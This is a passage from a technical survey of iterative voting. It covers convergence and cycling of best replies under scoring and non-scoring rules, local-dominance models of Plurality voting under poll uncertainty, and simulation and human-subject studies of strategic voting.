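Reyhani and Wilson, and independently Lev and Rosenschein, proved that direct replies under Veto always end, from any starting state. Reyhani and Wilson's proof mirrors their proof for Plurality. A candidate is a contender if it is winning now, or would win if one veto moved from it to the current winner. Direct replies never remove a contender under Veto, whereas they never add one under Plurality.

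To see this, let the scores include the tie-breaking fractions, so that no two are equal. Suppose a voter moves her veto from a to the winner b, and w wins as a result. We need to show that any candidate c who was a contender before this move is still one. If c is now winning, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, we move a veto from c to w and check that c wins.

1. If w is a, the two moves (a to b, then c to a) give the same scores as one move from c to b. Candidate c wins in that case, because it was a contender.
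2. If w is a third candidate, compare the scores after both moves with the scores after a single move from c to b, where c wins. The only differences are that w has one point less and a has one point more. Even with this extra point, a has fewer points than w had before losing one, because w has just beaten it. Since c beats w's earlier score, it also beats a.

If c is the old winner b, the "single move from b to b" is no move at all, and the argument still works.

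Once a voter has moved, the candidate she vetoes is one that was winning when she vetoed it, and that has therefore been a contender ever since. If she moves her veto to the current winner, the candidate she releases wins. She does this only if she prefers the released candidate to the current winner, so after her first move her veto only moves down her ranking. Her first move puts it in second place or lower, because she would not replace her favourite as winner. She can therefore make at most m − 1 moves, and a run takes at most (m − 1)n steps. Reyhani and Wilson's own bound is mn.

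They also corrected Lev and Rosenschein's smaller bound of (m − 2)n. In their counterexample, voter 1 ranks the candidates b, a, c, and voter 2 ranks them c, a, b.

| Vetoes of voters 1 and 2 | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| b, c | a | voter 1 moves her veto from b to a |
| a, c | b | voter 2 moves her veto from c to b |
| a, b | c | voter 1 moves her veto from a to c |
| c, b | a | none |

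The run takes three steps, which is more than (m − 2)n = 2. Lev and Rosenschein's convergence proof still holds, because it requires only some finite limit on the number of such steps.

Indirect replies can still produce a cycle. In an example by Meir, candidate a starts with one fixed veto. Voter 1 ranks the candidates b, c, a, and voter 2 ranks them a, c, b.

| Vetoes of voters 1 and 2 | Total vetoes of a, b, c | Winner | Next change |
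|---|---|---|---|
| c, b | 1, 1, 1 | a | voter 1 moves her veto from c to b |
| b, b | 1, 2, 0 | c | voter 2 moves her veto from b to c |
| b, c | 1, 1, 1 | a | voter 1 moves her veto from b to c |
| c, c | 1, 0, 2 | b | voter 2 moves her veto from c to b |

Voter 1 ranks a last but never vetoes it. If she vetoed a in the first row, c would win and the run would end. Veto, like Plurality, is therefore order-free acyclic but not strongly acyclic.

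Reyhani and Wilson extend the result to random tie-breaking, provided that voters move only when the new lottery stochastically dominates the old one. The bound is again mn steps.

### Cycles under Borda and k-approval

Borda can cycle with two voters and three candidates, even from the truthful state. In Reyhani and Wilson's example, voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c, and voter 2 ranks them b, c, a.

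| Ballots of voters 1 and 2 | Scores of a, b, c | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc, bca | 2, 3, 1 | b | voter 1 changes to acb |
| acb, bca | 2, 2, 2 | a | voter 2 changes to cba |
| acb, cba | 2, 1, 3 | c | voter 1 changes to abc |
| abc, cba | 2, 2, 2 | a | voter 2 changes to bca |

All four changes are best replies. Each also puts the new winner first and the old winner last, which is the closest equivalent of a direct reply under Borda. So the type of restriction that works for Plurality and Veto does not help here.

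Reyhani and Wilson explain that their proof does not carry over to Borda because it relies on two successive moves having the same effect as a single one. A Borda ballot changes several scores at once, so two improving replies rarely combine into one.

Their example for 2-approval has four candidates. Voter 1 ranks them a, c, d, b, and voter 2 ranks them d, b, c, a. The run again starts from the truthful state.

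| Approvals of voters 1 and 2 | Scores of a, b, c, d | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ac, bd | 1, 1, 1, 1 | a | voter 2 replaces b with c |
| ac, cd | 1, 0, 2, 1 | c | voter 1 replaces c with b |
| ab, cd | 1, 1, 1, 1 | a | voter 2 replaces c with b |
| ab, bd | 1, 2, 0, 1 | b | voter 1 replaces b with c |

Voter 1 approves a throughout. She would be content to approve only a, but the rule requires her to give a point to a second candidate, and voter 2 exploits that point each time.

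### Two voters who can never settle

These two games have no Nash equilibrium, so no choice of replies or order of moves can make the voters stop. Meir showed this for k-approval. Suppose k is at least 2, there are at least 2k candidates, and candidate x wins all ties. Voter 1 ranks x first and voter 2 ranks x last.

Voter 1 can make x win whatever ballot voter 2 casts. She approves x, and if voter 2 does not, she gives her other approvals to candidates whom voter 2 has not approved. No candidate then has more points than x. But voter 2 can stop x whatever ballot voter 1 casts, by not approving x and approving some other candidate whom voter 1 approves. That candidate has two points and x has at most one. So in every state, one of the two voters has an improving reply.

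The same argument works for Borda with three or more candidates. Suppose voter 1 ranks a first and voter 2 ranks a last. Voter 1 can always elect a by putting it first and listing the others in the reverse of voter 2's order. Then a has at least m − 1 points, the others have at most m − 1, and a wins ties. Voter 2 can always stop a by putting it last and giving first place to the other candidate voter 1 ranks highest. That candidate gets at least 2m − 3 points, while a gets at most m − 1.

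Borda and k-approval are therefore not even weakly acyclic. Meir had concluded this for Borda from the three-candidate cycle, arguing that each voter on it has only one improving reply. In the third row, however, voter 1 could also elect b, so the conclusion needs the argument above.

Meir and colleagues stress that these counterexamples have only two voters and that larger elections may well be weakly acyclic. Adding voters whom the scheduler never picks usually extends a cycle to a larger election. This method may fail for counterexamples to weak acyclicity, because the extra voters' moves may allow the election to reach an equilibrium. Weak acyclicity requires only that some order of moves does so.

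A Borda election with four voters, also from Reyhani and Wilson, shows how this can happen. The voters' rankings are acb, acb, cab and cba. Four best replies lead from the truthful state to the ballots abc, abc, cba and bca, where b wins with five points to a's four and c's three. If voter 1 moves next, she changes to acb and elects a, and voters 1 and 4 can then repeat a four-step cycle forever. If voter 3 moves next instead, she returns to her truthful ballot, cab. Candidate a then wins with five points, and no voter can gain by changing her ballot.

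Under k-approval with n voters, an equilibrium always exists if n is at least three and there are more than kn candidates. In one such equilibrium, every voter approves the candidate who wins ties, and no two voters share any other approval. Meir notes that this does not settle whether voters can reach an equilibrium from every state.

### The only two scoring rules that converge

Lev and Rosenschein proved that Plurality and Veto are the only scoring rules under which best replies are guaranteed to converge. The two halves of this theorem have different assumptions.

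- Under Plurality and Veto, every run ends from any starting state if voters make direct best replies and a fixed order of the candidates decides ties.
- For any other scoring rule, and for any deterministic way of breaking ties, there are preferences for which best replies can cycle from the truthful state.

For the second half, they construct separate cycles for scoring rules with two, three, and four or more different values. Most of the cycles involve four candidates. To cover larger elections, they add candidates and voters who all rank the original candidates above the new ones. These voters cast every order of the original candidates equally often, which gives each original candidate the same number of extra points and leaves the new ones too far behind to win.

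One of their cycles had appeared in *Convergence of Iterative Voting* (Lev and Rosenschein, 2012). The cycle uses Borda, with voter 1 ranking the candidates a, b, c, d and voter 2 ranking them c, d, b, a.

| Ballots of voters 1 and 2 | Scores of a, b, c, d | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| abcd, cdba | 3, 3, 4, 2 | c | voter 1 changes to badc |
| badc, cdba | 2, 4, 3, 3 | b | voter 2 changes to dcab |
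| badc, dcab | 3, 3, 2, 4 | d | voter 1 changes to abcd |
| abcd, dcab | 4, 2, 3, 3 | a | voter 2 changes to cdba |

No ties occur, so this is a cycle of improving replies under any tie-breaking rule. Meir objects that the replies are not always best replies. In the first row, voter 1 could vote abdc, which gives all four candidates three points. If a wins that tie, she gets a result she prefers to b. Voter 2 has a similar option in the second row if c wins a four-way tie.

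We can answer this objection by naming the candidates to suit the tie-breaking rule. Some candidate must win a four-way tie, and if we call that candidate b, all four changes are best replies. The theorem therefore holds for Borda with four candidates under every deterministic tie-breaking rule, as Lev and Rosenschein claimed.

With three candidates, any scoring rule can be written as (1, α, 0) with α between 0 and 1. Plurality has α = 0 and Veto has α = 1. Reyhani and Wilson found cycles for every value in between when ties are broken alphabetically. The two-voter Borda cycle is still a cycle for α up to one half. For larger values, they use four voters, two of whom never change their ballots.

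The theorem covers only best replies, so it does not rule out that a scoring rule is order-free acyclic under some other restriction. In 2016, Meir and colleagues listed this question and the question of weak acyclicity as open for scoring rules other than Borda and k-approval. For three candidates and 0 < α ≤ 1/2, both questions are answered by the argument that two voters can never settle, because voter 1 can still force a tie that a wins and voter 2 can still prevent it.

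### Approval voting

Under Approval voting, voters may approve as many candidates as they like. Meir showed that this difference from k-approval restores order-free acyclicity. If a voter's best reply elects x, she can approve x alone instead, and x still wins because it keeps its points and no rival gains any.

If all voters follow this habit, each voter's ballot names a single candidate after her first move. The voters who have moved are then playing Plurality, and the ballots of those who have not moved yet act as fixed votes. Sequences of direct best replies under Plurality always end, so only finitely many moves can occur before another voter moves for the first time. There are at most n first moves, so the run ends.

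In the 2-approval example, voter 2 would start by approving only c, who would win with two points. Voter 1 would then approve only a, who would tie with c and win the tie-break. Voter 2 could not make any other candidate beat a, so the run would end after two moves. Without this habit, the original cycle is still possible, since all four of its changes are also best replies under Approval voting.

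Meir adds that the result also holds when voters may approve at most k candidates each. The convergence proof carries over to range voting, where voters give each candidate a number of points up to some maximum, since a voter can again give points only to the candidate she wants to elect.

### Rules that are not based on points per place

In 2017, Koolyk, Strangway and colleagues, in *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules*, examined the following rules.

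- Maximin counts, for each pair of candidates, how many voters rank the first above the second. A candidate's score is its lowest count against any rival.
- Copeland gives each candidate its number of majority wins against single rivals, minus its number of losses.
- Bucklin elects the candidate whom a majority places among its top k for the smallest k.
- STV (single transferable vote) repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those votes on to the next candidate on each ballot.
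- Ranked Pairs goes through the pairwise results from the largest majority to the smallest, and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. The candidate at the top of the resulting ranking wins.

They proved that best replies can cycle under all five rules and under a variant of Copeland that breaks ties by the strength of the rivals each candidate has beaten. Their Maximin example has four voters and three candidates. Voter 1 ranks the candidates bac, and voter 2 ranks them cab. Voter 3 always votes cab, and voter 4 always votes bca.

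| Ballots of voters 1 and 2 | Maximin scores of a, b, c | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| bac, cab | 1, 2, 2 | b | voter 2 changes to abc |
| bac, abc | 2, 2, 1 | a | voter 1 changes to cba |
| cba, abc | 1, 2, 2 | b | voter 2 changes to cab |
| cba, cab | 0, 1, 3 | c | voter 1 changes to bac |

The run starts from the truthful state. In the second row, voter 1 makes her favourite, b, win by moving it from first place to second. Her new ballot ranks c above a, so a no longer has the support it needs against c.

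Koolyk and colleagues also found that cycles remain if voters always put the new winner first, if they also put the old winner last, if they choose the best reply closest to their current ballot, or even if each voter may only swap two neighbouring candidates. For STV and Ranked Pairs, finding a best reply is NP-hard, so voters would probably need a simpler way to choose their ballots. Nobody has ruled out that these rules are weakly acyclic, and Meir and colleagues list the question as open.

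### Limiting the moves

Stricter limits on how voters may change their ballots do make them stop changing them. In *On the Convergence of Iterative Voting*, Obraztsova, Markakis and colleagues bring together three limits from earlier work (M1, M2 and the k-pragmatist rule) and add some of their own. In all of them, voters start with truthful ballots and a fixed order breaks ties.

| Limit | What a voter may do | Rules under which every run ends |
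|---|---|---|
| M1, or second chance | If the winner is neither of her two favourites, move her second choice to the top | all |
| k-pragmatist | Move to the top her favourite among the k candidates with the highest scores | scoring rules |
| M2, or best upgrade | Move to the top her favourite among the candidates who can win and whom her ballot already places above the current winner | scoring rules, Copeland, Maximin |
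| Upgrade | Move the new winner up any number of places and leave the others in order | Maximin |
| Unit upgrade | Move the new winner up exactly one place | Bucklin, and scoring rules where neighbouring places differ by at most one point |

Under M1, every run ends because each voter can move only once. For the others, Obraztsova and colleagues use two general conditions, each of which guarantees convergence.

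The first, function monotonicity, requires that the winner's score, including the tie-breaking fraction, never falls. Every improving reply changes the winner, and no two candidates have the same fraction, so the score must rise. If the scores are whole numbers, each reply raises it by at least 1/(m + 1), so the run ends within (m + 1)(S + 1) steps, where S is the highest score any candidate can have.

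M2 meets this condition because a voter only rearranges candidates above the current winner, so the winner's score stays the same and whoever wins next must beat it. The argument also holds for much less restricted moves. Under any scoring rule, voters can rearrange their ballots as they like, provided they leave the current winner in its place. Under Copeland and Maximin, which depend on pairwise comparisons, they must also keep the same candidates above it.

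The second condition, set monotonicity, concerns each voter's set of potential winners. This set contains the candidates she could elect by a permitted improving reply, plus the current winner if that candidate was in her set one step earlier. No voter's set may ever gain a candidate. In addition, either some voter's set must shrink at every step, or there must be a limit q on how many moves in a row a voter can make in favour of the same candidate. A candidate who leaves a voter's set cannot return, so each voter has at most one such series of moves for each candidate, and the run ends within qmn steps.

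Neither condition implies the other. The winner's score can fall under Bucklin with unit upgrades, even though voters' sets never grow. Under Borda with M2, a voter's set can grow, but the winner's score never falls. The conditions are also not necessary for convergence. Obraztsova and colleagues give a Borda election in which upgrades of any size violate both conditions, but this does not show that such upgrades can cycle.

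Under Maximin, voters can cycle if they may swap any two neighbouring candidates, but not if they only move the new winner up. Voters who only move the new winner up can't change the result by helping a third candidate against the current winner, as voter 1 does in the Maximin cycle when she puts c above a.

However, these limits can forbid every improving reply a voter has. In the two-voter Borda game, b wins in the truthful state, and voter 1 could elect her favourite, a, by moving b from second place to last. None of the limits in the table allows this. She has no permitted move because a is already at the top of her ballot, so the process stops immediately. The result is not a Nash equilibrium, since this game has none.

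Convergence under such limits therefore does not count as order-free acyclicity. Obraztsova and colleagues acknowledge that voters may stop while they still want to change their ballots, and leave open which limits guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

### How often voters cycle in simulations

Koolyk and colleagues also simulated elections with ten voters and four candidates under their six rules. They drew preferences either uniformly at random or from a single-peaked distribution, where the candidates lie on a line and each voter prefers candidates closer to their ideal point. For each combination of voting rule, voter behaviour and distribution, they generated 1,000 elections and ran each one 100 times with different orders of moves.

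Millions of runs revealed no cycles, although some of the runs cut off after 10,000 steps, fewer than 6,000 in all, may have been cycles. About 78% of the truthful states were already equilibria for the replies voters were allowed to make. When voters did move, most combinations took fewer than ten steps on average.

These results are compatible with the counterexamples, which depend on particular preferences and often on a particular order of moves. The results provide little information about very small groups, where each voter has more influence. The two-voter Borda game, for example, never ends, regardless of the order of moves.

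Almost all the runs that hit the limit involved voters who chose the best reply closest to their current ballot. Under Copeland with single-peaked preferences, such voters took more than 25 steps on average. Making smaller changes slowed the process here and led to a larger number of distinct equilibria.

The choice of voting rule affected the final winner more than the voters' behaviour did. Koolyk and colleagues found that, in elections where at least one voter moved, the truthful winner was also the final winner at least 55% of the time under Copeland, but at most 45% of the time under STV or Bucklin. If the ballots produce a Condorcet winner, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival, Copeland always elects that candidate, while STV and Bucklin may not.

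Koolyk and colleagues compared candidates' Borda scores on the voters' true preferences to judge whether the new winners were better. Under STV, revising votes raised the winner's score considerably, and the effect was about twice as large with single-peaked preferences. The improvement was smaller under Bucklin. Under Maximin, the winner's score fell more often than it rose. Koolyk and colleagues suggest that a Condorcet winner usually already has a high Borda score, so rules that elect one from truthful ballots leave little room for improvement.

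## Plurality when voters are unsure of the scores

So far, voters have known the exact scores and have moved only when a single ballot would change the result. In a large electorate, one ballot can rarely do this, so almost every state is a Nash equilibrium.

### Too many equilibria

Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014), in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, use the example of 100 voters of whom 45 currently vote for a, 40 for b and 15 for c. Suppose ties go to a and all of c's supporters rank b second. Together they could elect b by 55 votes to 45, so we would expect many of them to switch to b. But a single switch leaves a ahead by 45 to 41, so it is not an improving reply, and voters who move only when they have an improving reply never start moving.

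Nash equilibrium also does little to predict the winner, since even a candidate every voter ranks last wins in some equilibrium. Meir adds that any benefit from revising votes becomes negligible in large electorates, because hardly anyone changes their vote.

One remedy is to assume that voters slightly prefer honesty, so that a truth-biased voter votes for her favourite unless another ballot would elect someone she likes better. This removes many of the absurd equilibria, but sometimes no equilibrium remains. Another remedy is to assume that voters are lazy, meaning that they abstain whenever their ballot makes no difference. In a typical equilibrium of that model, only one person votes. Neither assumption gives c's supporters a reason to switch to b, because truth-biased supporters still vote for c and lazy ones abstain.

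### Changes that cannot hurt

A supporter of c who is unsure of the scores does have a reason to switch. If a and b might be tied, her vote could decide between them, whereas a vote for c looks wasted. Economists usually model this with probabilities. In Myerson and Weber's 1993 theory, for example, each voter maximises her expected utility given how likely each outcome is. Meir and colleagues object that people are notoriously bad at estimating probabilities, and that the approach requires numerical utilities instead of just a ranking.

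Local dominance needs neither. Let S be the set of score vectors that a voter thinks possible, leaving out her own ballot, and let f(s, x) be the winner if she adds a vote for x to the scores s. Ballot x locally dominates ballot y if

- for every s in S, she likes f(s, x) at least as much as f(s, y), and
- for at least one s in S, she likes f(s, x) more.

Conitzer, Walsh and Xia introduced this definition in 2011 for a single manipulator and allowed S to be any set. Meir and colleagues apply it to all voters and build S from the announced scores. In iterative voting, these are the current scores, which may still change before the vote closes. In an election, they may come from an inaccurate poll.

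A voter keeps her ballot unless another one locally dominates it. If several do, she switches to the one whose candidate she likes best. Meir later added the condition that no other ballot may dominate the new one, since otherwise she might want to change her vote again at once. In a voting equilibrium, nobody casts a locally dominated ballot.

The set S contains all score vectors within distance r of the announced scores, where r is the voter's uncertainty level. Meir and colleagues consider several distances, including these four.

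- Added or removed votes: it takes at most r additions and removals, in total, to get from one score vector to the other.
- Per candidate: each candidate's score may be off by at most r votes.
- Multiplicative: each candidate's score may be off by a factor of at most 1 + r.
- Changed votes: at most r of the other voters switch to a different candidate, so the total number of votes stays the same.

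From here on, distance means added or removed votes unless stated otherwise.

If r = 0, the voter believes that only the announced scores are possible. Ballot x then dominates y exactly when switching from y to x is an improving reply, so voting equilibria are Nash equilibria. With Meir's extra condition, every move is also a best reply. Without it, a voter who stops voting for the winner might switch to a popular favourite of hers who cannot win, even though another ballot would have given her a better result.

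If r is so large that a voter thinks every score vector possible, local dominance becomes ordinary dominance. Let y be any candidate other than her least favourite. In some possible state, everyone else is far behind and y beats her least favourite only if she votes for y, so no other ballot dominates a vote for y. A vote for her favourite does dominate a vote for her least favourite, because it is never worse and sometimes better, so she rules out only her least favourite.

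### The poll with 45, 40 and 15 votes

A supporter of c leaves out her own ballot, so she starts from scores of 45, 40 and 14. The table shows how her vote affects the result in five nearby states.

| Scores of a, b, c without her ballot | Distance | Winner if she votes c | Winner if she votes b | Winner if she votes a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 44, 14 | 4 | a | a | a |
| 45, 45, 14 | 5 | a | b | a |
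| 45, 46, 14 | 6 | b | b | a |
| 45, 40, 44 | 30 | a | a | a |
| 45, 40, 45 | 31 | c | a | a |

Suppose she ranks the candidates c, b, a. Her vote can elect b instead of a only if the two are tied without it. They are five votes apart, and each added or removed vote narrows the gap by at most one, so r must be at least 5. Switching to b could hurt her only if c could win with her vote. Because a wins ties, c must at least tie a without her vote, which takes 31 added or removed votes. Ballot b therefore dominates ballot c for every r from 5 to 30.

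If she ranks the candidates c, a, b instead, she wants to keep b from winning. Candidate a wins a tie without her help, so her vote matters only if b is one vote ahead. That takes six added or removed votes instead of five. The upper limit is the same as before, so she moves to a for every r from 6 to 30.

With less uncertainty, she thinks the result is settled and has no reason to change her ballot. With more uncertainty, she thinks c might still win and keeps voting for c. The other distances give the same pattern with different limits.

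| Distance | Voter c, b, a moves to b | Voter c, a, b moves to a |
|---|---|---|
| Added or removed votes | r from 5 to 30 | r from 6 to 30 |
| Per candidate | r from 3 to 15 | r from 3 to 15 |
| Changed votes | r from 3 to 18 | r from 3 to 18 |
| Multiplicative | r from about 0.071 to just under 0.8 | r from 0.075 to just under 0.8 |

Suppose again that all 15 supporters of c rank b second, and that everyone has r = 5. They start switching to b one at a time. After 11 switches, a has 45 votes, b has 51 and c has 4. The remaining four stay with c because a could not catch up with b even with five extra votes, and b wins. If r is between 9 and 30, all 15 switch. With best replies, a would have won.

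### A threshold for possible winners

A voter only needs to know which candidates are possible winners, so she does not have to go through every score vector in S. A possible winner is a candidate who wins, once her ballot is added, in at least one state she thinks possible. Meir and colleagues proved that these are the candidates whose scores are above a certain threshold.

We again use adjusted scores, which include the tie-breaking fractions. Let w be the candidate who leads without the voter's ballot. Then c is a possible winner for her exactly when

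adjusted score of c > adjusted score of w − (r + 1).

If the inequality holds, we can add r votes to c and then the voter's own vote, which puts c ahead of w and everyone else. If it fails, c still trails w in every possible state, because adding or removing r votes narrows the gap by at most r, and her own vote narrows it by one more.

With the per-candidate distance, c can gain r votes while every rival loses r, so the threshold is 2r + 1 votes below the leader. With the multiplicative distance, a possible winner needs about 1/(1 + r)² of the leader's votes.

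The threshold for changed votes is less simple because it depends on all the scores, not just the leader's. In the poll, 16 switches from a to c would put c ahead of a once our voter adds her ballot, but b would still have 40 votes. It takes 19 switches for c to beat both.

The threshold also makes a voter's response easy to predict. Suppose she currently votes for y, who is not a possible winner, and her favourite possible winner is x. Switching to x either makes x win or leaves the result unchanged. The switch cannot hurt her, because whoever would otherwise win is also a possible winner. Whether it can help her depends on whether x is leading.

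- If x is behind, we can add votes to x one at a time until her vote decides the election. This takes at most r votes, so she moves to x.
- If x is leading, her vote can matter only if a rival could overtake x without it. The rival must be less than r votes behind, in adjusted scores, instead of r + 1. This accounts for the difference between 5 and 6 in the poll.

In the second case, if no rival is close enough, x wins in every possible state unless she helps to elect someone she likes less, so she keeps her ballot. Any other ballot that dominates y would also have to be for a possible winner, and she likes x best of those, so she either stays with y or moves to x.

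A voter whose candidate is a possible winner is more reluctant to move. She may prefer another possible winner, but her current vote could be stopping a candidate she likes even less from winning. She is sure to have a reason to move only if there are at least two possible winners and her current candidate is the one she likes least.

### Why voters with equal uncertainty stop

Meir and colleagues proved that if all voters have the same r, start from the truthful state and move one at a time, they reach a voting equilibrium within n(m − 1) steps. Such an equilibrium therefore always exists. The case r = 0 is the earlier result on best replies from the truthful state, so let r be at least 1.

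We say a candidate is in the race if its adjusted score, counting everyone's ballot, is less than r + 1 behind the leader's. Usually this is the same as being a possible winner. The exception is a voter's own candidate, because she leaves out her ballot when she judges it. If that candidate is losing, it is a possible winner for her only if it is less than r behind.

The proof shows that four things are true of every move:

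1. The candidate whom the voter leaves is out of the race afterwards.
2. She likes her new candidate less than the old one.
3. The winning score does not fall.
4. No candidate joins the race.

Suppose this has held so far and a supporter of y is about to move. She prefers y to every other candidate in the race. If this is her first move, y is her favourite of all the candidates. If she has moved before, y was her favourite possible winner when she chose it, the candidate she abandoned dropped out of the race, and no candidate has joined the race since.

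It follows that y is a losing candidate and not a possible winner for her. Otherwise, her vote for y would decide between y and its strongest rival in some possible state. Any other ballot would then elect somebody she likes less than y, so no ballot could dominate her current one.

If y is leading, this argument requires a second candidate in the race, and there always is one. If the leader is alone in the race at the start, nobody moves. Later, a voter who moves to a trailing candidate either brings it closer to the leader or puts it in front, with the old leader less than one vote behind. A voter moves to the leader only if some rival is less than r votes behind, and her vote leaves that rival less than r + 1 votes behind.

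The four statements now follow. Since y is not a possible winner for her, it is more than r behind the leader, and losing her vote puts it more than r + 1 behind. She moves to her favourite possible winner, who is in the race and whom she likes less than y. The leader keeps all its votes, so the winning score does not fall. The only candidate who gains a vote was already in the race, so no candidate joins it.

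Each voter's ballot therefore only moves down her ranking, at most m − 1 times. The n voters together take at most n(m − 2) steps, because a vote for a voter's least favourite candidate never dominates her current ballot.

The proof also shows that if anybody moved, then in the final state either everyone votes for a candidate in the race, or those who don't all prefer the current winner to every other candidate in the race. The four voters who stay with c in the poll are an example of the second case. The moves stop when b is six votes ahead of a, which is r + 1.

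The theorem also holds for the per-candidate and multiplicative distances. *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* later removed the assumptions that all voters have the same r and that they start by voting truthfully.

Local dominance alone does not remove every absurd equilibrium. If all 100 voters support a candidate they hate and r is small, each of them sees only one possible winner and has no reason to move. Meir and colleagues therefore combine local dominance with truth bias and give voters a second uncertainty level, k. A voter who has no move under r goes back to her favourite, unless her current ballot gives a better result in some state within distance k. If k is greater than r, voters who start from the truthful state still reach an equilibrium within 3nm steps. They consider it natural for k to be greater than r because people need less reason to stick with a decision than to make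 a new one.

### What happens in simulations

Meir and colleagues also simulated elections with 10, 20 or 50 voters, three to eight candidates, and preferences drawn from six types of distribution. In some distributions, voters' preferences were independent, while in others voters formed large groups or had single-peaked preferences. They generated 200 elections for each of the 108 combinations and ran each election 100 times. In most runs, the voters started by voting truthfully and moved one at a time in random order, with r between 0 and 15.

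The value of r mattered most. As r increased from zero, the number of moves voters made rose to a peak and then fell, as in the poll. The peak was typically at r = 0 with ten voters and at a higher r in larger electorates. Using the multiplicative distance instead of counting added or removed votes made little difference.

The theorem guarantees that every run from a truthful start ends. Meir and colleagues also started some runs from random ballots, for which they had no proof at the time. All of these runs ended too, though voters sometimes switched back and forth first. Near the peak, 75% to 85% of the random starting states for an election led to the same winner, so local dominance narrows down the outcome far more than Nash equilibrium does.

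Votes also became more concentrated when voters made more moves. Near the peak, over 75% of voters ended up supporting two candidates, and in some distributions all of them did. This matches Duverger's law, the observation that Plurality elections tend to become contests between two candidates. When Meir and colleagues gave voters different values of r, the two leaders received a similar share, but other candidates more often kept a few votes, as they do in real elections.

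The winners were usually better than the truthful Plurality winners. They agreed more often with the winners under Borda and Copeland, were more often Condorcet winners, and had higher total utility when Meir and colleagues used Borda scores as utilities. The improvement was greatest at or near the peak. However, agreement with Maximin did not typically increase, and agreement with Borda did not generally increase when the voters formed two or three large groups.

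Much of this improvement probably comes from the concentration of votes. Once only two candidates have supporters, the one more voters prefer usually wins, so a Condorcet winner who is one of the two is very likely to win. Truthful Plurality uses only voters' first choices, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these results are not evidence that uncertainty would help under a rule that already uses full rankings.

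Meir and colleagues found similar patterns in real preferences. In data on the German elections of 1969, 1972 and 1976, each with 100 voters and three parties, nearly all the third party's supporters deserted it. In two of the elections this did not change the winner, and in the other it replaced the Plurality winner with the Condorcet winner for every r from 1 to 30. They also tested 225 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data. Most of these had a clear winner from the start, so there were few moves or none.

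### Do people vote this way?

The simulations assume local dominance, so they cannot test whether real voters follow it. For *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting* (2015), Tal, Meir and Gal recruited over 300 people online for two experiments with three candidates. They assigned each participant a ranking of the candidates and paid them according to who won.

In one experiment, each participant saw a poll of 103, 1,009 or 10,007 voters and then voted once. A computer drew the other votes at random in proportion to the poll. Participants earned 10 cents if their favourite won, 5 cents if their second choice won, and nothing if their last choice won.

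Tal and colleagues set aside the participants who always voted for their favourite and the few who seemed to vote at random. The rest, who were the large majority, voted as follows with 1,009 voters in the poll.

| Position of the participant's favourite in the poll | Vote |
|---|---|
| first | 92% voted for their favourite |
| second | 70% voted for their favourite |
| last, with the second choice leading | 73% voted for their second choice |
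| last, with the second choice in second place | 64% voted for their second choice |

The last two rows fit local dominance, because a voter with a moderate r deserts a favourite that is far behind. The second row does not fit, because many participants deserted a favourite in second place to vote for the leader. Under local dominance, a voter should stay with a second-placed favourite if it is a possible winner, and if it is too far behind, the leader is the only possible winner and she has no reason to move.

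The size of the gaps between candidates' scores should matter too, because a voter with a given r responds to a threshold. Tal and colleagues varied the gaps and found only weak effects. How far the last candidate trailed had a statistically significant effect with 103 voters but practically none with 10,007. Participants paid much more attention to the order of the candidates than to their scores.

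In the other experiment, groups of three, five or seven people could revise their votes in turn, starting from the truthful state. They saw everyone's current ballot but not the others' preferences. Tal and colleagues again left out those who voted at random or always truthfully. When the best reply required a change of vote, the remaining participants in groups of five made it about 60% of the time and kept their vote about 35% of the time. When no change could improve the result, over 90% kept their vote.

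The exceptions to this last figure made up almost a third of all moves to a less preferred candidate. Best replies cannot explain these moves, but local dominance might, because a voter who thinks the scores may still change could well make them. Tal and colleagues suspected more sophisticated reasoning but did not test whether local dominance accounts for it.

Between 75% and 89% of the games converged, depending on group size, and nearly all of these ended in a Nash equilibrium. The games that did not converge did not necessarily cycle, because the experiment stopped each game after five to ten rounds and counted it as converged only if nobody had changed a vote for two rounds.

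*Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2018) divides participants in the poll experiment into three types. About 10% to 15% always voted truthfully. About 40% often compromised when their favourite was last, and otherwise voted truthfully. The remaining half also tended to vote for their second choice when it led the poll, which is called leader bias.

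A year later, Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test in *Modeling People’s Voting Behavior with Poll Information*. They collected over 14,000 votes from 520 new participants and added data from two earlier studies. For each person, they fitted r to nine tenths of the votes and used it to predict the rest. They did the same for several rival models.

Local dominance performed far worse than the best model, and so did the maximisation of expected utility. The best model scores each candidate separately. Let u(c) be the voter's utility if c wins, and let A(c) be a number between 0 and 1 that rises with c's share of the poll. The voter then chooses the candidate with the highest value of

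(u(c) + ε)^α × A(c)^(2 − α),

where ε is a small constant. If α = 2 she always votes truthfully, and if α = 0 she always votes for the leader. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that even local dominance may ask too much of voters, because it requires them to think about possible ties.

Local dominance did much better after a small change that makes a voter who sees only one possible winner vote for that candidate instead of her favourite. This version came second overall. Much of the original model's failure thus comes from leaving out this leader bias, and its threshold may still reasonably describe when voters see a contest as open.

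These experiments are a limited test of iterative voting. Most of the data come from people who voted once after a poll, with three candidates and a few cents at stake. In large polls, their vote had almost no chance of changing the result, so even a careless choice barely reduced their expected earnings.

Leader bias does not prevent convergence in the setting of the theorem, where all voters have the same r of at least 1, start truthfully and move one at a time. A voter with leader bias who sees only one possible winner votes for it. Her move takes a vote from a candidate who cannot win and gives it to the leader, whom she likes less. The winning score rises, and no other candidate becomes a possible winner. Once she supports the leader, any candidate she prefers is too far behind to win even without her vote, so she does not move again while the leader is the only possible winner. All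 four statements in the proof remain true, and the process still ends within n(m − 1) steps. The smaller bound of n(m − 2) no longer follows, because a voter with leader bias may end up supporting the candidate she likes least.

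## Plurality when voters differ in their uncertainty

The convergence theorem for local dominance assumes that all voters have the same uncertainty level r, start by voting truthfully and move one at a time. Real voters trust polls to different degrees, and many react to the same poll. In *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty*, Meir dropped all three assumptions together and proved that voters still eventually stop changing their votes.

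### A continuum of voters

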